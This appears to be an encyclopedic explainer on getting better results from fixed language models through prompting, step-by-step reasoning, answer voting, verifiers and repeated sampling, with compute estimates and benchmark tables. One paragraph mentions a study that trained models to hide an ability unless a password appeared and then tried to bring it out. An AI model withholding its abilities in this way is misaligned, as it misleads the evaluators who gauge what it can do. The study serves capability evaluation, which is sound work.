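# Improving AI models without a training run: prompting, sampling, tools and harnesses

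## What counts as a gain without a training run

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it through a long computation that sets the billions of numbers the program runs on, and those numbers usually stay fixed afterward. People can still get better work out of the finished model by asking it to reason step by step before answering, collecting many answers and keeping one, or placing it inside a larger program that supplies tools and a memory. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews methods of this kind, along with some that need a little more training, and estimates that most of them raised scores on standard tests by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Whether such gains count as cheap, or as coming without training, depends on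 how those terms are defined.

### What a language model computes

A model receives text as tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. For every token in its vocabulary, it computes the probability that this token comes next. The models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an influential early study of how performance grows with size, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Ordinary software then draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A long answer takes thousands of these steps. Because the draw is usually random, the same question can produce a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next.

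The probabilities depend on the incoming text and on the model's weights (also called parameters), which are the numbers set during training. The weights are the same for every user and every question. A model on its own also has no memory between calls (Hugging Face, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, 2026), so everything it can use for a task must be in its weights or in the text it receives. Training changes the weights, while methods that leave the model fixed change the text or what happens to the output.

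### How training changes the weights

Pre-training comes first and usually uses the most data. The developer runs the model on existing text and compares its predicted probabilities for the next token with the token that actually came next. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly to make that token more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as worked solutions or instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them (for instance, by checking a mathematical answer), and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable.

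*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a current model that went through all of these stages. The Chinese company DeepSeek pre-trained its larger model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens. It then made separate specialist versions for areas such as mathematics and coding, each by fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Finally, it trained a single model to match the specialists' probabilities, a technique known as distillation. Each of these steps changes weights, so each is a training run.

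DeepSeek, like other developers, uses "post-training" for the training stages that follow pre-training. Davidson and colleagues use "post-training enhancement" for anything that improves a model after its initial development, including prompting, which involves no training. A gain attributed to "post-training" may therefore come from a very large reinforcement learning run or from one extra sentence in a prompt.

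### Two rules of thumb for compute

Researchers measure computation, or "compute", in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For a model with P parameters, two approximations cover most purposes:

- Training on D tokens takes about 6 × P × D operations.
- Running the finished model takes about 2 × P operations per token.

Running a model takes two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training needs the same forward calculation and then a backward one, which finds how each weight should change. The technical guide *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* counts four operations per weight for the backward pass, which brings the total to six. Two of the four find the change for the weight itself, and the other two pass the error signal back to earlier layers.

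The European Commission also uses the training formula in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain duties under the EU's AI Act. In one worked example, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²² operations.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is far larger, with 1.6 trillion parameters, but it uses only 49 billion of them for each token. Taking 49 billion as P, pre-training needed about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and running the model needs about 9.8 × 10¹⁰ per token. The compute used for pre-training could therefore process about 99 trillion tokens, or roughly 100 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. Inference compute, the computation used each time someone runs a trained model, is tiny for a single answer compared with training compute, but it is no longer tiny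 when added up across all the answers a popular product generates.

Both rules leave out attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to those before it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives a fuller estimate for one token,

2P + 2 × (number of layers) × (length of the text) × (width of the model),

and the second term is negligible only while the width is much greater than a twelfth of the text's length in tokens. With texts of a million tokens that condition fails, and DeepSeek redesigned its attention mechanism largely for that reason. For a model that works for hours and rereads a long record of its own actions, 2 × P per token is best read as a minimum.

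### Prompts, harnesses, benchmarks and elicitation

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it starts to write, including the question and any instructions, examples, documents and tool results. A few-shot prompt places several solved problems before the new one. These examples change the probabilities of the next tokens, often for the better, without changing the model's weights.

A harness is the program around the model. It assembles the prompt, calls the model, runs the tools the model requests, stores notes and decides when to stop. A model can write a request to run code, for example, but the harness has to run it and return the result. Many people call the harness a "scaffold", and usage is still unsettled. Hugging Face wrote its glossary after one of its staff asked researchers at a 2026 machine learning conference what the two words meant and got differing explanations.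 The glossary uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs the model, but notes that well-known products use "harness" for everything except the model. The broad sense is more useful for discussing what can improve without training, since none of those parts involves the weights.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench Verified consists of reported problems from public Python software projects, and a solution passes if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the others. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that scores on it rose from 40% to more than 80% in a year. It also says that a test of an agent, meaning a model that acts in a loop through a harness, always tests the model and the harness together. A rising score alone is therefore not enough to show which of them improved.

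Elicitation means getting a model to show, more reliably, an ability that it already has. To call a gain elicitation, we have to know that the ability was already there. *The Elicitation Game* ensured this by training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out by other means. On multiple-choice questions, prompting techniques recovered the hidden ability, but activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs, did not. With ordinary models, we don't know beforehand whether the ability is there, so when a new prompt raises a score, it can be hard to tell whether the prompt uncovered an ability or supplied something that was missing.

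Safety evaluators use the word "elicitation" more broadly. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, advises evaluators to do at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, and to provide the best available harness (METR, 2024). That makes sense when the aim is to learn the most that anyone could get a model to do, but it means that a gain from "elicitation" in such a test may come partly from training.

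### Methods that train nothing, and methods that train a little

Few-shot examples, step-by-step prompts, voting among several answers and agent loops all leave the weights unchanged, but some methods often grouped with them involve training. Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and several other tools. This took little computation compared with training the original model. The fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps of 128 texts, each 1,024 tokens long. With about 6 billion parameters, the training formula gives roughly 10¹⁹ operations, compared with 1.5 × 10²² for the original model. WebGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that answers questions with the help of a web browser, was fine-tuned on 6,209 recorded demonstrations by people. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this fine-tuning used 10 to 25 million tokens,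 compared with 300 billion in pre-training.

The table gives estimates by Davidson and colleagues for selected methods. Tree of thoughts searches through alternative lines of reasoning. The agent loop is a program named LATS, measured on a set of programming problems. Fitted retrieval adds a way to look up stored text.

| Method | Extra training, as a share of the original training compute | Inference compute, as a multiple of plain use |
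|---|---|---|
| Few-shot examples | none | 5 to 50 |
| Step-by-step prompt | none | about 10 |
| Tree of thoughts | none | about 100 |
| Agent loop | none | about 80 |
| Toolformer | about 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT | about 0.01% | 1 |
| Fitted retrieval | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
| Trained verifier, choosing among 100 answers | about 0.05% | about 200 |

The figures are rough and describe models from 2023 or earlier. The figure of 1 for WebGPT looks too low, because a model that reads web pages before answering also has to process their tokens. Still, the methods in this selection that need no training multiply inference compute, while most of those that need a little training barely raise it.

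Some methods need a training run in one form but not in another. A verifier, which judges candidate answers, needs no training if it is a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether code works). If it is a second model trained to recognise correct solutions, a training run has taken place even though the model that writes the answers stays fixed, so the method belongs with Toolformer and WebGPT. Davidson and colleagues describe a version of retrieval that needs fine-tuning, but a harness can also simply search a database and paste what it finds into the prompt.

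Reasoning models, which developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before they answer, are the most important case today. Developers now widely use more inference compute in this way, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Turning up the effort setting on such a model changes no weights, so the improvement from low effort to high effort is a gain from a fixed model. But the model's skill in using the extra tokens came from training, so comparing a reasoning model with an older model that lacks this training mixes gains from training with gains from a fixed model.

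### Three costs behind "almost free"

Finding a better prompting method takes resources, as does preparing a model to use it, and every later use takes extra resources. Calling a better prompt "almost free" fails to distinguish between these three.

Finding a gain without a training run can take very little compute. Suppose a researcher tries a new prompt on 500 tasks, five times each, at 10,000 tokens per attempt. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro this takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, around one four-millionth of the pre-training compute, and a thousand such trials would still use only about 0.025% of it. Experiments on agents use more. If each attempt ran to a million tokens, the thousand trials would use about 2.5%, not counting the compute for attention. Failed ideas are also quick to undo because, as Hugging Face remarks, a prompt at the inference stage is just text that a developer can change and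 redeploy.

People's time is harder to price, and published accounts are more likely to omit the cost of discovering an improvement than any other cost. Davidson and colleagues do not estimate human labour. The European Commission's rules for counting training compute let developers leave out purely diagnostic testing, and also exploratory research that helps a model only through what people learn from it.

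Preparation, in the middle column of the table, is the one-time work a method requires. A prompt needs none and the light-training methods need little, though someone has to collect the demonstrations or label the answers, and be able to change the model's weights or train a second model.

Some methods use extra compute every time the model answers. A step-by-step prompt that stretches a 1,000-token answer to 10,000 tokens adds about 9 × 10¹⁴ operations per answer on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That is negligible for a researcher who asks 500 questions, but after about 11 billion answers the extra compute would equal the whole of pre-training. Large services do reach such volumes. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* took an old figure of 100 billion tokens a day for OpenAI and found that a year of inference already used about as much compute as a year of training.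 Davidson and colleagues say that one-time costs matter most to someone who wants to demonstrate that a model can do something, while inference costs matter most to someone who wants to offer the ability to millions of people.

### Why forecasters care

Many forecasts of AI progress start from the growth of training runs, and few organisations can pay for a run of 10²⁵ operations. If experiments a million times smaller produce large gains in existing models, progress may depend less on ever larger training runs. A shortage of chips or electricity would then slow progress less than those forecasts imply, and many more people could contribute.

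An improvement made without a larger training run may still involve training. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reported that the leading score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 10% to about 25% during 2025, and that this and similar improvements came largely without larger training runs. That description could include a developer applying more reinforcement learning to an existing model, which is still a training run and may use a great deal of compute. Measuring what experiments that use little compute can achieve on their own requires keeping the model's weights fixed and seeing how much the scores change.

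## Prompting a model to reason step by step

Few-shot prompting became common in 2020 with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. Until then, people usually fine-tuned a copy of a language model for each task. With GPT-3, a few examples in the prompt were often enough, because a model that predicts the next token tends to continue the prompt's pattern. This worked for simple questions but much less well for problems that take several steps. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) tested a later version of GPT-3 on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems. The model solved 10.4% of them with no examples and 15.6% with either two or eight.

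### Putting the working into the examples

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) changed the few-shot prompt only by adding the working to each exemplar (solved example). In one exemplar, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The ordinary version follows the question with only "The answer is 11". The chain-of-thought version first shows that the two cans hold six balls, then continues "5 + 6 = 11" and gives the answer.

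The new problem is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the exemplar showed only the final answer, the model answered 27. When the exemplar also showed the working, the model wrote that 3 apples were left, added 6 and gave the correct answer, 9.

Wei and colleagues, who worked at Google, wrote eight exemplars of this kind by hand and used the same eight on four benchmarks of word problems. A fifth benchmark was multiple-choice and had four exemplars of its own. They tested five families of models: GPT-3, apparently in versions that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions; Codex, OpenAI's model for code; and Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2. Each model gave one answer per problem. (Voting over several chains of reasoning came later and raised scores further.)

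| Model | Parameters | GSM8K, answers only (%) | GSM8K, with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| Codex | not stated | 19.7 | 63.1 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

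The previous record was 55%, set by a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a trained verifier. The largest PaLM beat it without any training for the task. Scaling PaLM from 62 to 540 billion parameters with ordinary exemplars had added about 8 points to its score, while writing out the reasoning steps in the exemplars added 39.

Wei and colleagues concluded that step-by-step prompting helps only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. The threshold is approximate, since the method tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model. Below about 10 billion parameters, it lowered most scores. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and some never reached a final answer that the scoring program could read.

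The gain also depended on how many operations a problem needed. On word problems that need only one, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without reasoning in the exemplars. On MultiArith, whose problems need several, adding reasoning raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%. The researchers also read 50 of LaMDA's correct GSM8K solutions and found that nearly all the reasoning was sound. Of 50 wrong solutions, 46% were almost right, with an arithmetic mistake or a missing step, and the rest contained serious misunderstandings.

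### What the ablations rule out

An ablation changes or removes one part of a method to test whether it matters. Wei and colleagues ran three on the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA. MAWPS, in the last column, is a collection of mostly easier word problems.

| What the exemplars contain | GSM8K (%) | MAWPS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 |
| Row of dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 |
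| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 |

The equation-only prompt tests whether the benefit comes simply from writing down an equation before solving it. On GSM8K it does not, because the hard part is turning the story into an equation. In one problem, a player scores 4 points in twenty minutes and 25% more in the next twenty. Prompted for only an equation, LaMDA wrote one that came to 6, but it reached the correct answer, 9, when it worked through the two periods in sentences. On MAWPS, where the equation is easier to see, writing it down gave about half the gain of full step-by-step reasoning.

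In the dots test, the model wrote as many dots as the equation had characters. Processing these extra tokens meant it did more computation without recording any intermediate result. The score did not improve, which rules out extra computation alone as the explanation for this model. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman cite similar failures with Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), but caution that larger models might behave differently.

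Exemplars that put the reasoning after the answer still contain all of the reasoning. If the reasoning helped by calling up relevant knowledge from training, it should have helped there too. It did not, so the model's answer must depend on the steps it has already written.

LaMDA was weak, scoring at most 14.3% in that comparison, but the largest PaLM showed much the same pattern. The exact wording mattered less than the presence of reasoning. On GSM8K, exemplars by two other members of the team scored 15.5% and 17.6%, and exemplars written by crowd workers scored about 12.6%. But on a task that tracks whether a coin is still heads up, one person's exemplars scored 99.6% and another's 71.4%. For reversing a list of five items, two members of the team could not write exemplars that worked, while a third wrote some that solved the task perfectly.

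### An instruction in place of examples

Kojima and colleagues then showed that models could reason step by step without exemplars. Their method calls the model twice. The first prompt contains the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model writes out its reasoning. The second contains the question, that reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", so that the model gives a number that a program can score.

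On the same version of GPT-3 as before, the one-sentence instruction raised accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith. Eight exemplars with reasoning did better still, at 48.7% on GSM8K and 93.0% on MultiArith, but someone has to write them, and they need to fit the task. With exemplars from a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions, the model scored only 27.0% on MultiArith.

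"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" compared sixteen phrases on MultiArith. "Let's think about this logically" gave 74.5%, and "Let's think" gave 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel" gave 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, both close to the 17.7% the model scored without an added phrase. Phrases helped if they led the model to write out its reasoning, but small differences in wording among those phrases changed the score by more than 30 points.

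Some of the apparent gains came from weak baselines. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the instruction seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But the plain prompt reached 54.3% once the researchers changed the phrase that asks for the final answer, so the form of the answer accounted for nearly all of that gain. The gains on GSM8K and MultiArith remained after the same change. On CommonsenseQA, the instruction lowered the score slightly.

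### Why written steps help

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that passes every token through a fixed number of layers. The number of layers limits how many sequential steps the model can use to compute the next token. A longer input lets the model do more work in parallel but does not add sequential steps. When the model writes a token, however, that token goes back in at the first layer, so later calculations can build on earlier results.

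Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time, and the model has to give the final order after hundreds of swaps. To answer immediately, it must combine all the swaps within its fixed number of layers. If it writes the order after each swap, it can work out each new order from only the previous one and the next swap, which is a small calculation however many swaps there are.

Theorists have used circuit theory to make this precise. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that the theory is suitable because a transformer's layers resemble those of a circuit, each doing many operations in parallel. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a constant number of layers, a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input length, and gates that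 may take a majority vote. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, such a transformer cannot track the five cups through arbitrarily many swaps or decide whether a path leads from one point of a directed network to another.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how this changes when the model may write intermediate tokens. For an input of n tokens, the answer depends on how the number of intermediate tokens grows with n:

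- With about log n of them, the model gains little. It still cannot solve the path problem, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which so few steps help.
- With a number proportional to n, it can imitate any finite-state machine, meaning any device that reads its input once and keeps track of a limited number of states. The five cups are an example, with 120 possible orders.
- With a number that grows as a power of n, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

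These results follow from a general relation. Write TIME(t) for the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) for those that some transformer can solve with about t intermediate tokens. Then, leaving out logarithmic factors,

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²).

The left side holds because a transformer can use each token to record one step of the machine. The squares on the right reflect the computation that attention requires, since each new token attends to all the earlier ones.

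Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that allowing more steps keeps expanding the set of solvable problems. For any reasonable budget r(n) of at least n tokens, and any ε > 0, some problems are solvable with r(n)¹⁺ᵋ tokens but not with r(n). The relation above already implies a gap between a budget and its ninth power. To prove a gap between closer budgets, they assume that two nearby budgets solve the same problems. By adding dummy symbols to the inputs, they show that the next budget up would solve no more problems either, and repeating this step eventually contradicts the known gap.

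These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with suitable weights. They don't show that training finds such weights, and they use an idealised form of attention. They also describe inputs of unlimited length, while benchmark problems are short enough that a deep model may solve many of them without writing out intermediate steps. The theory explains why exemplars with reasoning can help a model solve problems longer than those in the exemplars. The largest PaLM model was given exemplars that showed, one step at a time, how to join the last letters of the words in two-word names. It then gave the correct answer for 63.0% of four-word names, a task it failed with ordinary exemplars.

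By the same theory, a row of dots should bring at most a limited benefit, because dots add room for parallel work but carry no intermediate result back to the first layer. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found such a benefit in newer models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of easy competition problems when it had to answer at once, 50% after a run of dots and 51% after the numbers from 1 to 300. With up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, it solved 90.6%. Filler did not help every model. GPT-4.1 gained nothing significant from it on generated arithmetic problems, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53.2% to 31.8%. The result of the 2022 dots ablation therefore holds for the models it tested but not for all later ones, although written reasoning still accounts for most of the gain.

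Chain-of-thought prompting is only partly elicitation, meaning bringing out an ability the model already has. The ability to take each small step must already be in the weights, which is why the prompt did not help small models in 2022. But writing the steps down also lets the model combine them, which it may have no way to do if it answers immediately.

### What the discovery cost

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems. Allowing 1,000 tokens for each, including the exemplars and the answer, one run on the largest PaLM takes about

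2 × 540 billion × 1,000 × 1,319 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Google trained PaLM on about 780 billion tokens, which by the rule of thumb for training took

6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

The test run that showed the jump to 56.9% therefore took about one 1.8-millionth of the compute used to train the model.

The research took more compute than one successful run, because it also included controls and variants. On GSM8K, Wei and colleagues tried eleven kinds of exemplar on the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, each in five orders. At 1,000 tokens per problem, those 55 runs come to about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one part in 130,000 of PaLM's training compute. If a hundred failed ideas had each needed a full GSM8K run on PaLM, they would have added less than 0.01% of that training compute. The team nevertheless did most of its ablations on LaMDA because, it said, further queries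 to PaLM and GPT-3 were limited and expensive.

The discovery also required more than compute. Other researchers had already trained models to write out intermediate steps, and the list-reversal task shows how much could depend on who wrote the prompt. The experiment also needed a large model. Anyone who had tried the same exemplars only on the 8-billion-parameter LaMDA would have seen the score fall from 3.2% to 1.6%, and might well have dropped the idea. The discovery was therefore cheap only for people with access to a model that someone had already paid to train, though they did not need to own it. Kojima and colleagues, most of them at the University of Tokyo, ran their GPT-3 experiments through OpenAI's paid online service.

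### Step-by-step prompts on newer models

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) combined published results with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, and found that the large gains from step-by-step reasoning were in mathematics, logic and other symbolic tasks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, answering directly was almost exactly as accurate as reasoning first, unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. This fits the theory, since recalling a fact does not require a long series of dependent steps. Much of the benefit on symbolic tasks came from carrying out the steps correctly, and a dedicated solver did that even better.

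Developers have since trained models on large amounts of worked reasoning, so the size at which the technique starts to work has fallen. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this partly to fine-tuning for chain of thought and notes that distillation can pass the skill to much smaller models. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that "Let's think step by step" raised the GSM8K score of Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model from 2024, from 67.3% to 81.4%. In 2022, models of that size did worse when they reasoned.

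Models with more training in reasoning gain less, because they write out their steps without being told to. For Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for mathematics, the same instruction raised accuracy only from 83.8% to 86.1%. With exemplars from GSM8K's training set, accuracy fell to 74.2% or lower. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that such exemplars distract the model, which has to copy an unfamiliar style and format as well as solve the problem. Using Mathstral's own solutions as exemplars removed most of the loss, which supports this explanation.

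Reasoning models have even less to gain. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 2*, found that step-by-step instructions improved these models only marginally and made them take 20% to 80% longer. Non-reasoning models improved modestly on average, but their answers varied more. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested a stronger request, the prompt that DeepSeek uses to get maximum effort from its V4 models. In the standard test setting, reasoning models wrote 10% to 15% more tokens, and their accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

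Prompting a model to reason first can still have large effects in particular cases. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, it raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% at one level of the test but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points. At another level, which required replies in a strict data format, 11 of 13 models produced valid output less often when they reasoned first. Mistral-7B's share of valid replies dropped from 70.4% to 7.3%. Such a drop is weak evidence about spatial reasoning, because a reply in the wrong format is marked wrong even if the model worked out the right answer.

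Other changes of wording have had mixed results. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School told six models to act as experts, then asked them graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. The personas did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes did harm, according to Penn Today, the university's news site. Repeating the prompt has worked better. In a typical transformer, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so a second copy lets every part of the question draw on the whole question. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports 47 wins and no losses in 70 tests with reasoning turned off, without longer answers. With reasoning on, the effect was neutral to slightly positive.

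The shrinking value of exemplars also affects how researchers measure other methods. Many model reports still use few-shot chain-of-thought prompts as the baseline, and Pushkin and colleagues warn that this makes models look weaker and new techniques look better than they are. Mathstral scored 74.2% with the few-shot prompt and 83.8% with the problem alone, so a technique that reached 83.8% would appear to add almost 10 points when it did no better than the bare problem. The program that reads the answers can also produce a false gain. With one exemplar, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.0% when the program looked for the benchmark's own answer format, and 86.9% when a further prompt asked the model to state its final number.

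## Sampling many answers and choosing one

Even when a model reasons step by step, one mistake can make the answer wrong. Because the software draws each token at random, a second attempt at the same problem may avoid the mistake. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how much the attempts differ. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, the odds are 4 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the odds become 16 to 1, and at 2 they become 2 to 1. At 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding, and repeated attempts give the same answer.

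Low temperatures suit a single attempt, but the more varied answers produced at higher temperatures help when there are many attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that a small code model did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt per problem and at 0.8 with a hundred.

### Taking the most common answer

The simplest way to use several attempts is to let them vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, did this in three steps:

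1. Give the model a chain-of-thought prompt, with worked examples.
2. Sample many chains of reasoning (40 in the main experiments) instead of one greedy chain.
3. Ignore the reasoning and return the final answer that occurs most often.

In one problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other first calculated that the second stop was at mile 45. The method relies on the fact that sound chains tend to reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while flawed chains tend to reach different answers.

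The table shows results for the largest PaLM model. AQuA and SVAMP are further sets of mathematics problems, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions.

| Benchmark | One greedy chain (%) | Vote of 40 chains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| AQuA | 35.8 | 48.3 |
| SVAMP | 79.0 | 86.6 |
| MultiArith | 94.7 | 99.3 |
| StrategyQA | 75.3 | 81.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 85.2 | 88.7 |

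Voting also worked when the prompt contained "Let's think step by step" instead of examples. It raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 43.0% to 69.2%. Weaker models gained less. The 20-billion-parameter UL2, for example, went from 4.1% to 7.3%.

Weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability the model gave the whole chain made almost no difference (74.1%, against 74.4% without weighting). PaLM gave right and wrong chains similar probabilities, so the probabilities were a poor guide to which chains were right. Agreement between chains was a better guide, because the winning answer was right more often when a larger share of chains supported it. Forty chains take about 40 times as many generated tokens as one, but 5 or 10 usually brought most of the gain.

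Voting requires answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, whereas two correct programs or essays will rarely be identical. Voting also fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose that on Henry's problem a model gives the right answer, 25, in 30% of its attempts and the wrong answer 40 in 45%, with the rest scattered over other numbers. A single attempt is right 30% of the time, but a vote of 100 attempts is right only about 4% of the time, because the more common answer almost always wins with so many votes. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this limit the modal ceiling, after the mode, the statistical term for the most common value. About 30 of those 100 attempts still contain the right answer.

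### Measuring what many attempts contain

To separate finding a right answer from recognising it, researchers use pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They also call it coverage. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A task that the model solves 5% of the time has a pass@100 of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. At 1% per attempt the figure is 63%, and at 0.1% it is just under 10%.

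In practice nobody knows p exactly. Chen and colleagues therefore generate n samples for each task, with n at least as large as k, count the number c that are correct, and average this quantity over all tasks:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k samples out of n, so the fraction is the share of those picks that contain no correct sample. If one of 10 samples is correct, half of the possible groups of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. The simpler formula with p = 1/10 would give 41%. On average, the simpler formula gives too low a value, while the estimator gives the correct one.

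A benchmark's pass@k is the average of the pass@k values for its tasks, as *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) sets out. Two models with the same pass@1 can therefore have very different pass@k at larger k. A model that solves every task 5% of the time has a pass@100 of 99.4%, while a model that always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the others stays at 5%. This is also why researchers use pass@k to test whether a harness adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

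Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems they wrote by hand, each with unit tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in one attempt and 70.2% in at least one of 100 attempts. For a version with further fine-tuning, the figures were 37.7% and 77.5%. But when the researchers chose one of the 100 programs without running the tests, by taking the one with the highest average log-probability per token, that version solved only 44.5%. For about 33% of the problems, the samples included a correct program that this method did not choose.

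### Training a model to choose

One way to choose an answer is to train a verifier to score them. In best-of-n sampling, the verifier scores n answers and the program returns the one with the highest score. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a dataset of math word problems, and used it to train such a verifier. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each one, and labelled every solution by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a second model to predict, after each token, the probability that the solution would be correct.

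On new problems, using a verifier to pick the best of 100 solutions improved the score about as much as making the fine-tuned model 30 times larger. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which suggests that the verifier relied on fairly crude signs of a bad solution. The labels used to train the verifier were imperfect, since a solution can reach the correct number through faulty reasoning.

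With the 6-billion-parameter models, performance rose as the number of solutions sampled per problem increased to about 400, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to rare wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly scores highly. The more solutions it scores, the more likely one of these is to be ranked first.

### Thousands of attempts at one problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how far coverage rose with up to 10,000 independent attempts using the same prompt. The tasks included math word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), formal proofs, competitive programming (CodeContests) and real software issues (SWE-bench Lite). They stopped at 250 attempts for SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is a whole session of reading and editing code.

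| Model and benchmark | One attempt (%) | Many attempts (%) | Number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9 | 56 | 250 |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02 | 7.1 | 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27 | 57 | 10,000 |
| All Pythia models, CodeContests | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

The best system at the time solved 43% of the SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt at each. The last row shows that repeated sampling does not help a model whose chance of success is too small. The model in that row may have had so small a chance because its training data contained little code.

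Coverage c often followed a regular curve,

c ≈ exp(a × kᵇ),

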